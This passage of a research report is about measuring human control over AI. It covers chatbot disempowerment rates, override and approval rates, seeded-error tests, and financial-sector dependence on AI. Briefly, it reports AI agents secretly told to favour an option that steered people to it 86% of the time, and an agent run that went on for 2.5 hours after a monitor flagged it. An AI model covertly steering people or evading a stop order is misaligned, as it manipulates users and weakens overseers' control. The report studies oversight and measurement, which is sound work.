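Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 of them. The other two severe kinds each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. When *Who's in Charge?* also counted moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% in those on health or on society and culture. It was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

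The study also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship, and in 0.018% they seemed to regret something they had done. These rates are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to go back and tell it.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year but stayed below 10%. It rose most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may explain the rise, but users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers do not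 claim to know which explanation is right.

A change in the mix of conversations can produce a trend like this. Suppose that 10 of every 100 conversations concern relationships, with a rate of 8%, and 90 concern coding, with a rate of 1%. The overall rate is 1.7%. If half of the coding conversations then move to another product, the overall rate rises to about 2.3%, even though the rate for each subject has not changed. The researchers found that rates had also risen within the riskiest subjects, so a change in the mix cannot explain the whole trend.

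The data's narrow coverage is a larger limit for monitoring gradual disempowerment. The data come from one company and show each conversation in isolation, so nobody can follow a user who gives up a little more control each month. They also cover only people who chose to consult an AI, so they would miss someone whose bank used AI to refuse them a loan. According to the paper, gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. However, the researchers have published their prompts and rating scales, so other companies could run the same measurement on their own users.

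### Shares with no common base

*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, aims to gather indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society for people concerned about gradual disempowerment. A dashboard like this makes figures easier to find, but the figures above cannot be averaged because they are percentages of different things, and none is a percentage of decisions. Labour's share is a percentage of income, the Census Bureau's figure is a percentage of firms, and Anthropic's is a percentage of conversations.

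The share of consequential decisions that AI makes would be closer to what a monitor wants to know, but calculating it requires the total number of consequential decisions, which nobody has. This is the denominator problem. Courts record their rulings and banks their loan applications, but no one records every time a manager drops a candidate or an app chooses which job adverts a person sees.

The total also depends on where one decision ends and the next begins. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to list every meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. If a session with those shares contained ten decisions of each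 kind, the person would have made 9 of the 20, or 45%. If the model had listed the same execution work as 90 smaller decisions, the person's share would have been 25 of 100, or 25%, even though who did what had not changed.

Counting is also difficult because some decisions matter more than others, so a count has to weight them. The figures below are for an invented city. The stakes column counts one parking appeal as 1 and rates the other decisions against it.

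| Decision | Number a year | Made by AI | Stakes of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking-fine appeals | 9,000 | 8,100 | 1 |
| Benefit claims | 900 | 450 | 10 |
| Bail rulings | 100 | 0 | 500 |

AI makes 8,550 of the 10,000 decisions, or 85.5%, but those decisions account for 12,600 of the 68,000 points when weighted by stakes, or 18.5%. Newspapers could use the same table to report either that machines run the city or that people do.

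The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that in the next year people take back 500 parking appeals and AI takes over 50 of the bail rulings. AI's share by number falls from 85.5% to 81%, which looks like people regaining control, but its share by stakes rises from 18.5% to almost 55%.

Someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can affect AI's share as much as the facts do. If the city rated a bail ruling at 50 instead of 500, AI's share by stakes in the first year would already be about 55%. A government that wanted a reassuring figure could get one by changing a single weight. Any published share would therefore need the unweighted counts beside it.

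### Sampling the same decisions every year

Statisticians face a similar problem with prices. They cannot record every purchase in a country, so they track the prices of a fixed basket of goods. A monitor could likewise choose a few types of decision that matter in most countries, draw a random sample of real cases of each type every year, and record how each was decided. The monitor might sort the cases into those a person decided without AI, those a person decided after seeing an AI recommendation, and those AI decided alone.

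This would largely solve the denominator problem within each type of decision, because a bank, for example, knows how many loan applications it received. The samples need not be huge. With 1,000 cases sampled a year, a rise from 20% to 25% in the share that AI settled alone would be clear, since the margin of error on the change is a little under 4 percentage points. A drift of 2 points a year would take about two years to detect.

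Some of AI's influence falls outside the case files, however, because it acts before a case begins or after it closes.

| Type | Cases to sample | What the sample would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | Applications to lenders | Customers to whom AI never offered a loan |
| Benefits | Claims for support | Recipients whom software later picks out for fraud checks |
| Hiring | Applications for advertised jobs | People to whom AI never showed the advert |
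| Bail | Rulings on release before trial | Arrests that began with a software alert |
| Triage | Patients arriving at emergency departments | People whom a symptom checker told to stay at home |

Most of these gaps are forms of the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe. Inspectors could narrow them by sampling people as well as files, for example by asking a random group of job seekers which adverts they had seen.

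A fixed panel also goes out of date. AI may start making decisions that nobody made before, such as setting a separate price for each customer, and a list drawn up in 2026 would not include them. Price statisticians deal with this by replacing items in the basket and measuring the old and new baskets side by side for a while. A panel of decisions could do the same, though it would lose some continuity. Institutions might also learn which decisions inspectors check, and keep people in charge of bail while automating parole. Adding a small new sample of decision types each year, announced only afterwards, would make that harder.

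The panel would work best as five separate results, because combining them would reopen the argument over weights. Its weakest category would be cases that a person decided after seeing an AI recommendation, because that category would include both judges who study the risk score and judges who approve whatever the AI recommends.

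## Human approval and override rates

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations or actions that a responsible human rejects, changes or stops. For example, measuring how often judges disagree with an AI risk score seems an obvious way to tell those who examine the score from those who simply follow it.

The override rate seems to be the most direct indicator of control, because an override shows a person rejecting an AI's recommendation, while a business survey shows only that a firm uses AI. It is also easy to collect wherever an office records both the AI's recommendation and the final decision. But an override rate of 3% could come from careful officials with an excellent AI system or from careless officials with a poor one.

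### How different offices get the same rate

The override rate depends on the AI's mistakes as well as on the people who check it:

o = e·d + (1 − e)·f

In this formula, o is the override rate, e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of errors that the human catches, and f is the share of correct outputs that the human wrongly rejects. The rate of justified overrides is e·d, and the rate of mistaken ones is (1 − e)·f.

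Three invented welfare offices all report an override rate of 3%:

| Office | AI error rate (e) | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs rejected (f) | Uncaught errors, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless officials, poor AI | 10% | 30% | 0% | 7% |
| Careful officials, good AI | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Officials who reject files at random | 10% | 3% | 3% | 9.7% |

Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose the rate in the office with careless officials falls from 3% to 0.9%. The AI may have improved, so that it is wrong on 3% of claims instead of 10%, while officials still catch 30% of its errors. Uncaught errors would then fall from 7% to 2.1% of claims. Or the AI may still be wrong on 10% of claims while officials now catch only 9% of its errors, and uncaught errors would rise from 7% to 9.1% of claims.

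The override rate becomes useful once someone measures the error rate separately. If reviewers never reject correct outputs, the rate of uncaught errors is the error rate minus the override rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, recommends comparing the two rates and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This argument holds only over enough outputs. If an AI system is wrong 1% of the time, a batch of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a perfect reviewer would then override nothing.

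Measuring the error rate also requires agreement on what counts as an error. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by AI agents as risky or not. Their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For some actions, then, reviewers will disagree about whether an override was justified.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

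Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's API to show how people supervise an agent as they get used to it. At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command. Users could switch to full auto-approval and could interrupt the agent at any point.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
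|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops. The rates of auto-approval and interruption both rose with experience, although auto-approval suggests that people are giving up control and interruption suggests that they are intervening. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise. Users who approve every step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to interrupt it to correct it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

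The interruption rate can rise while the total number of interventions falls. Suppose a new user has 100 turns of ten actions each, rejects 30 of the 1,000 actions and interrupts 5 turns, for a total of 35 interventions. An experienced user on full auto-approval, also over 100 turns, interrupts 9 and rejects nothing. The interruption rate has almost doubled, but the number of interventions has fallen by about three quarters. The experienced user may have stepped in at exactly the right moments, but neither the rejection rate nor the interruption rate measures that.

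Many interruptions had little to do with errors. Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause and found that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) on its API, though a person can be involved without checking anything. The company treats its estimates as upper bounds because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified a human where there was none. For example, it could mistake a message that an AI system was only moderating for a user's instruction. Human involvement was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

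Fewer interventions can also reflect better AI performance. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Approving 97% of prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The company was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of human review. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier approval rate of 93%. The rejection rate therefore fell from 7% to 3%, which could reflect better commands from the AI, less attention from users, or both.

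Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that measured d, the share of errors people catch. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

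The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous. Both should have made them more likely to catch it.

The experiment also suggests that the 3% rejection rate is a poor measure of safety. Suppose that 1% of real permission prompts were for harmful commands and that users rejected 13.6% of those. Users would then be rejecting harmful commands in only 0.14% of all prompts. The other rejections, about 95% of the total, would be of harmless commands, perhaps because the developer preferred another approach.

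Users were far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. This fits Anthropic's finding that people make most of the decisions about what to build and leave most of the execution to Claude. A combined rate would hide the difference. If a session contained one plan and 50 commands, the overall override rate would be about 3.7%. If people then stopped rejecting plans, that rate would fall only to 2.9%, even though they had given up the decisions they cared about most.

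Some platforms also let people change an action instead of accepting or rejecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to the operator, who can change its details before it runs. A log that records only "approved" or "rejected" would count a heavily corrected action as an approval.

### What happened when the prompts disappeared

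From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An AI classifier allows actions it considers safe and blocks risky ones. After a block, Claude usually finds another way or asks the user. Routine prompts return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

For these users, the change removed most of the prompts used to calculate an override rate. Suppose that 1,000 actions used to produce 1,000 prompts, of which users rejected 30. Under the new system, 20 of the actions reach a person, who rejects 5. The override rate rises from 3% to 25%, although people now reject a sixth as many actions. Treating the two rates as one series would suggest that human control had increased sharply.

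Even before August, about 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The 97% figure therefore covered only the prompts that people still saw. Enterprise customers did not switch in August, so the break in the series also came at different times for different groups.

A company could continue the approval-rate series by still asking people to approve or reject a small random sample of actions, much as price statisticians track an old basket of goods alongside a new one. Outsiders could not do this because only the company controls the approval prompts.

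The switch also illustrates the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In the experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. A developer who trusts that result has a good reason to accept the new default and then makes fewer decisions, but an override rate cannot show whether giving up those decisions was worthwhile.

### Officials who follow risk scores

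Police forces and prisons have used risk scores for much longer than developers have used coding agents. The evidence on these scores is mostly old and concerns fairly simple statistical formulas, but it covers decisions with much higher stakes.

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman will suffer further violence from a partner or former partner. A 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Officials also gave a figure of about 95% in a 2024 New York Times investigation, which The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. Officers may have kept accepting the score at the same rate, or officials may have repeated an old figure.

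Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, concluded from the 95% figure that police were leaving the decision to an algorithm. Supporting that conclusion also requires evidence about errors. The Star reported that about 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, had reported further harm. Some women in these groups would be harmed even if the scores were accurate. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. These cases suggest where officers might have intervened, but a review of only women who were killed cannot give the error rate for all women.

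In Catalonia, prison staff use the RisCanvi tool to assess whether inmates might reoffend. About a hundred validators decide whether its ratings are right. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* cites an official who said the validators agreed with the tool in at least 95% of cases. Data from 2014 show that it had given a medium or high rating to 77% of inmates who reoffended and a low rating to 57% of those who did not. More than four in five of its predictions of reoffending were wrong.

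These figures imply that about 11% of inmates reoffended and about 41% of the ratings were wrong in hindsight. If validators changed 5% of ratings and every change was correct, they would have fixed only about 12% of the errors. This illustration is rough because the agreement figure is more recent than the error data, and the Catalan authorities updated the tool in between. Validators also could not have foreseen every outcome.

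Following the tool may still have been sensible. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) found that help from an algorithm consistently made participants more accurate at predicting whether people leaving prison would return within two years for a new crime. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the Catalan tool, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and generally more lenient. If so, validators who overrode it more often might have kept more people in prison without making better predictions.

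Canadian prison staff disagreed with their rating scale more often than Spanish police did with theirs. According to a statement in parliament (openparliament.ca, 2023), the scale matched inmates' final security level in 75% of cases. For Black offenders, staff chose a lower security level than the scale in 16% of cases and a higher one in 9%. Raising and lowering the level affect the inmate in opposite ways, so a monitor would need to record the direction of each override. The higher rate does not prove that Canadian staff exercised more control than Spanish police, because the Canadian scale may have fitted individual cases less well.

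### Why people go along with AI

In a socio-legal study of both Spanish systems, Martínez Cristóbal blames automation bias for professionals' failure to use their own judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. An office could therefore lower its override rate just by requiring officials to complete a form whenever they disagree with the system.

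Incorrect AI advice can also make experts less accurate, as it did with dermatologists in a 2020 study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

AI can also influence people who believe they are choosing for themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 trial in which researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour. The people working with those agents chose that option 86% of the time. That figure alone does not show how many would have chosen it anyway. An override rate would count the other 14% of choices as independent and could not separate persuasion from agreement in the 86%.

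Even an unbiased reviewer might check less as AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that looked for wrong figures in AI-written drafts. The reviewer was told that looking up one figure would take 3 minutes and that missing an error would waste 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking a draft fully took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 27 in 600 drafts, or 4.5%, contained an error.

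If a human office followed that rule, it would check everything when the AI was wrong 10% of the time, and no errors would get through. If the AI's error rate then fell to 4%, checking would no longer be worthwhile and all the errors would get through, so the better AI would leave more mistakes in the final decisions. In the test, the AI reviewer did check more when told that errors were more common, though not in the pattern the theory predicted. Because the reviewer was an AI, the result is not direct evidence about people.

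Reviewers may also lose the ability to check AI recommendations. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI weakens the attention and expertise needed to supervise it. Theirs is a position paper that reviews earlier research, some of it based on users' own reports. If they are right, the officials in the welfare office could override fewer recommendations each year because they no longer recognise bad ones.

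### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test can measure reviewers' attention directly by placing a known wrong output among real ones to see whether they catch it. US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. US clinical laboratories must test samples whose correct results are known to their examiners but not to them. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, cite both precedents. They suggest planting flawed proposals among those that AI agents submit for major decisions at AI companies, and reporting the share that staff override.

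The test makes the override rate much more informative. If an office also plants some correct outputs to measure f, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the AI's error rate:

e = (o − f) / (d − f)

Suppose officials catch 60 of 200 planted errors, or 30%, and wrongly reject 1% of the planted correct recommendations. If they override 3% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, the AI's estimated error rate is 2/29, or about 6.9%, and around 4.8% of all claims would contain an uncaught error. These estimates are rough because, with only 200 planted errors, the catch rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

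The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. If officials caught 30% of planted errors but only 15% of real ones, the true error rate would be about 14%, and about 12% of claims would contain an uncaught error. An office could make planted errors realistic by reusing mistakes found on appeal. It would have to withdraw each planted decision before a claimant received it.

Reviewers may be more alert when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how many errors they normally catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who feared for their jobs might reject anything doubtful, which would raise both d and f.

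Offices can also check real decisions afterwards. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes comparing how often AI outputs are defective at different levels of human oversight. If claims that an official reviewed contained as many errors as similar claims that nobody reviewed, the review would be doing little. The claims would have to be similar because offices usually send the hardest cases to people.

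These measures cover only the cases that reach a reviewer. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and staff review about 50 of them, according to figures compiled by Pistillo and colleagues. If people reviewed a random 1% of outputs and caught 90% of the errors in them, they would remove only 0.9% of all errors. Pistillo and colleagues therefore also propose planting flaws across all AI activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

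### Time to think and power to stop

The time officials spend on each review is easier to record than the quality of their judgement. An official who approves a 40-page file in six seconds has not read it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the AI's work becomes more complex. Neither pattern proves inattention, because experienced staff work faster. If managers set a minimum time, officials could meet it by leaving a file open while they did something else. Review times are best interpreted alongside the results of seeded-error tests.

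How much review a system needs is also hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An office that planned staffing from accuracy alone could give its reviewers too little time.

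Reviewers who find a problem must also be able to act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding the AI should not harm a reviewer's career, as it could where managers judge staff by how many cases they close. In a hiring example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation and assess the applicant independently, while overseers responsible for the whole system can stop it.

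One way to measure people's power to stop an AI system is to time how long stopping it takes. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent's run did not end until 2.5 hours after the review began. In an override rate, this would count as one successful override, and the delay would not appear. A welfare ministry could measure such delays by running a drill in which an official orders a stop, and recording how long the software continues to settle claims.

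### A legal duty without a number

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems once its rules for them take effect. Castillo Ocaranza says these systems include the Catalan prison tool. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the abilities overseers must have. The Act does not set a minimum catch rate or review time, but a regulator could choose a way to measure each ability.

| What the overseer must be able to do | A possible measurement |
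|---|---|
| Notice when something is wrong | Share of seeded errors caught |
| Stay alert to automation bias | Catch rate at the start and end of a shift |
| Interpret the AI's output | Time per review, compared with the complexity of the case |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Override rate and direction, alongside the AI's error rate |
| Intervene | Time from an order to stop until the system stops |

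The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted in July 2026 that oversight is "not yet operationalized as a measurable requirement". It added that placing a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve outcomes, and recommended using people where uncertainty is high or a task calls for ethical judgement. An office that followed this advice would send its staff fewer but harder cases. Its override rate would probably rise even if the staff became no better at catching errors.

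The EU has postponed the duty for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Offices that began seeded-error tests before that date would have a baseline for checking later whether their reviewers were catching fewer errors.

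## Dependence of critical functions on AI

Dependence on an AI system is what a society would lose if the system stopped, until something else could do its job. It matters most for critical functions, the services whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as payments, electricity, hospitals and courts. An office may be unable to work without AI even if its reviewers catch every error planted to test them, because there may be too few reviewers to decide every claim themselves and the ministry may have no other system to use.

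A function can use AI heavily without depending on it much. A hospital might use AI to draft 3,000 letters a day, but if the software failed, doctors would write shorter letters and send some of them late. A grid control room might ask an AI model for only 20 forecasts a day but have no other way to decide which power stations to start. A count of AI outputs would score the hospital 150 times higher than the control room, even though the control room depends on AI more.

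A rough formula separates the parts of dependence:

cost of doing without = harm per day × days until a replacement works + cost of the replacement

If late letters cause 1 unit of harm a day and doctors take over after one day, the hospital suffers 1 unit of harm. If missing forecasts cause 50 units a day and a new forecasting system takes ten days to install, the grid suffers 500 units, excluding the cost of the new system. These numbers are invented, but financial supervisors already ask similar questions about real services. They ask how critical a service is, which corresponds to the harm per day, and how substitutable it is, which corresponds to the number of days needed to replace it. They also ask how concentrated its supply is, because that affects how many institutions would lose it at once.

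### What financial supervisors propose to measure

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, set out possible indicators of AI adoption and dependence in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025). The FSB divides the adoption indicators into direct ones, such as inventories of what firms use AI for, and proxies, such as patents, job roles and technology spending. It does not divide the dependence indicators this way, so the two right-hand columns below are an interpretation.

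| | Closer to a direct measure | Closer to a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; AI services listed in banks' recovery plans | Number of critical AI applications that firms declare in surveys |
| Concentration | Number of critical services that rely on one provider or on closely connected ones | Providers' overall market shares; exposure to AI services from particular countries |
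| Substitutability | Estimated time and cost of switching to another service | Price and performance of rival services; number of competing providers |

The proxies for substitutability are the easiest to collect, because price lists and performance rankings are public, but they could mislead badly. Two models might cost the same and score the same on every test, yet a bank that had built its forms, checks and staff training around one might need a year to switch to the other. The bank's own estimate of the switching time would be better evidence, though it would be partly a guess if the bank had never switched.

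For the financial system as a whole, the FSB suggests counting the systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI services, and adding up their share of the sector's assets. The count alone could understate the dependence, because 5 banks out of 100 would look like a small number even if they held most of the sector's assets.

### What the authorities could see

In early 2025 the FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption. Only a few seemed to be assessing how critical the AI services were, and several judged concentration by asking firms which providers they used most. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was examining in depth how easily a service could be replaced, so supervisors knew least about how long a replacement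 would take.

Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none collected it more often. Most reporting was voluntary, and respondents warned that the firms that choose to answer may not be typical. The surveys generally went to financial firms and not to AI providers, many of which fall outside financial supervision. Authorities also collected reports of technology failures in general, but the failures that involved AI were hard to identify. Definitions of AI also differed between countries.

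Some of the best public figures come from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The Financial Stability Board reports that third parties had implemented 33% of AI uses in British financial services, up from 17% in 2022. Firms rated only about 16% of these third-party uses as highly material.

These ratings are only partly reassuring, because each firm rated its own uses. A bank whose fraud filter fails can expect its customers to pay through another bank for a day. If every bank's filter failed at once, customers would not have that option, and a service that each bank had truthfully rated as minor would turn out to be critical for the country.

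The FSB's later work on AI has focused on guidance for firms. In June 2026 it consulted on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a list of 12 practices that it does not intend as an international standard. It reported that adoption seemed to have accelerated since 2024, although banks remained more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions. It published the final version on 15 October. The practices remain voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). One practice is for firms to manage their dependence on outside AI providers, including supply-chain concentration and business continuity, and the report lists the deskilling of staff among the risks.

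In an August letter to G20 finance ministers, FSB chair Andrew Bailey said that firms needed strong recovery capabilities and that critical outside providers needed to be resilient, according to the FSB's summary (2026). His main concern was cyberattacks using advanced AI. He wanted firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. In Britain, an FSB member, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) has since given examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn partly from supervisory work.

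Firms that follow the 12 practices will document their AI use, and supervisors could draw on those records. But the practices do not require anyone to report a common set of figures, so they do not by themselves fill the gaps that the FSB found in 2025. Basar (2026) reports in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that safe adoption of AI stays on the FSB's agenda for next year.

### Four vendors, two models

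Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with 100 equal suppliers scores 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score.

Suppose four AI vendors each serve 25% of a country's banks. The index by vendor is 4 × 25², or 2,500. If three of the vendors turn out to run on the same model, the shares by model are 75% and 25%, and the index by model is 75² + 25², or 6,250. If one cloud company also hosts both models, the index by cloud host is 10,000.

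| Level | Shares | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2,500 | 4 |
| Underlying model | 75%, 25% | 6,250 | 1.6 |
| Cloud host | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

Hidden sharing of models also makes backups less reliable. A careful bank might sign contracts with two of the four vendors so that one can cover for the other. In three of the six possible pairs, both vendors use the same model, so a bank that chose its pair at random would have a 50% chance of losing both services if that model failed. The contracts need not disclose that the vendors share a model.

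Supervisors therefore have to trace the supply chain beyond the vendor named in the contract. The FSB describes five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and user-facing applications. It considers specialised chips the most concentrated layer. Most banks are exposed to chip makers only through their cloud provider. A bank that builds on a freely available pre-trained model may have no formal contract with the model's developer, so a register of contracts would miss that link.

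The chain can also change without the bank knowing. In its 2026 consultation, the FSB warned that providers may replace the model behind a service without adequate notice, so an accurate register could be out of date within months. Keeping the register current would require vendors to declare which model and host they use and to report every change.

Published figures are too coarse to calculate the index, so a supervisor would need each provider's share. In the British survey, the top three model providers made up 44% of all the providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. That 44% fits an index anywhere from about 650 to about 1,940, depending on how the three divide it and how many other providers there are. The top three cloud providers had about three quarters of cloud use, which fits an index from about 1,900 to about 5,600.

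Even an exact index would measure only how concentrated the supply is. Banks that all use the same open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can keep running it on their own machines if the developer shuts down. That market could score the maximum of 10,000 and still be safer than one with four closed systems that each take a year to replace. Spreading the risk across providers also has drawbacks. The FSB notes that a firm with too many providers may struggle to manage them all.

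### Whether people could take over

The FSB's indicators of substitutability all concern replacing one AI service with another, and none covers whether people could do the work. This is sensible for some services. People cannot check card payments for fraud at the speed customers expect, so the realistic fallback is older software or a reduced service. But until recently people assessed loans and benefit claims and made diagnoses themselves, and whether they still could is central to human control.

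One of the FSB's case studies reports how much time AI saves a large insurer, but not how much the insurer depends on it. The insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. Staff used to need one working day for a simple case and two or three for a complex one. AI now drafts the assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews it. To estimate dependence, a monitor would also need to know how many underwriters could still write the drafts and how long each draft would take. If a draft took an hour by hand, the insurer would need about 25 full-time people. With only ten, about 2,400 requests would be waiting after a month.

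A switch-off exercise would measure dependence on AI directly. Organisers cut a team's access to AI and record how long the team keeps its service above an agreed minimum. A careless exercise could hurt people in settings such as hospitals and power grids, so each exercise has to be designed for its setting.

| Setting | A safe way to run it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Doctors reread a sample of earlier scans without AI | Findings missed, scans read per hour |
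| Grid operator | A shift runs a recorded day on a simulator with the AI forecasts removed | Hours until the first serious error |
| Benefits office | One region decides real claims by hand for a week | Claims decided, backlog, errors on later checks |

The two obvious indicators from such exercises are how long the service lasts and how many staff can still do the task, but they do not change in proportion to each other. Suppose a benefits office receives 500 claims a day, a trained official can decide 20 a day by hand, and the office can tolerate a backlog of 1,500 claims.

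| Officials who can still decide claims | Claims decided by hand per day | Days until the backlog reaches 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | No limit |
| 20 | 400 | 15 |
| 15 | 300 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 3.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first five departures reduce the time the office can manage from indefinitely to 15 days. The last ten reduce it only from five days to three, even though by then nobody is left who can train a replacement. A ministry would need to track headcount as well as the number of days, because if it tracked only days, it would see the sharpest fall early on and might later think that little was changing.

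Managers who know the date of an exercise could also make the results look better by putting their most experienced people on shift or clearing the backlog in advance. Random dates and randomly chosen teams would make this harder. A short exercise can also overstate how well a hospital would cope for a month, because staff can skip breaks and postpone other work only briefly. The count of staff who can still do the task should come from a test on old cases with known answers, because people who last did it three years ago may wrongly believe they still can.

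### Evidence that skills fade

The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for growths that could become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot these growths. From then on, the examination date determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

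Doctors found at least one adenoma, the main type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

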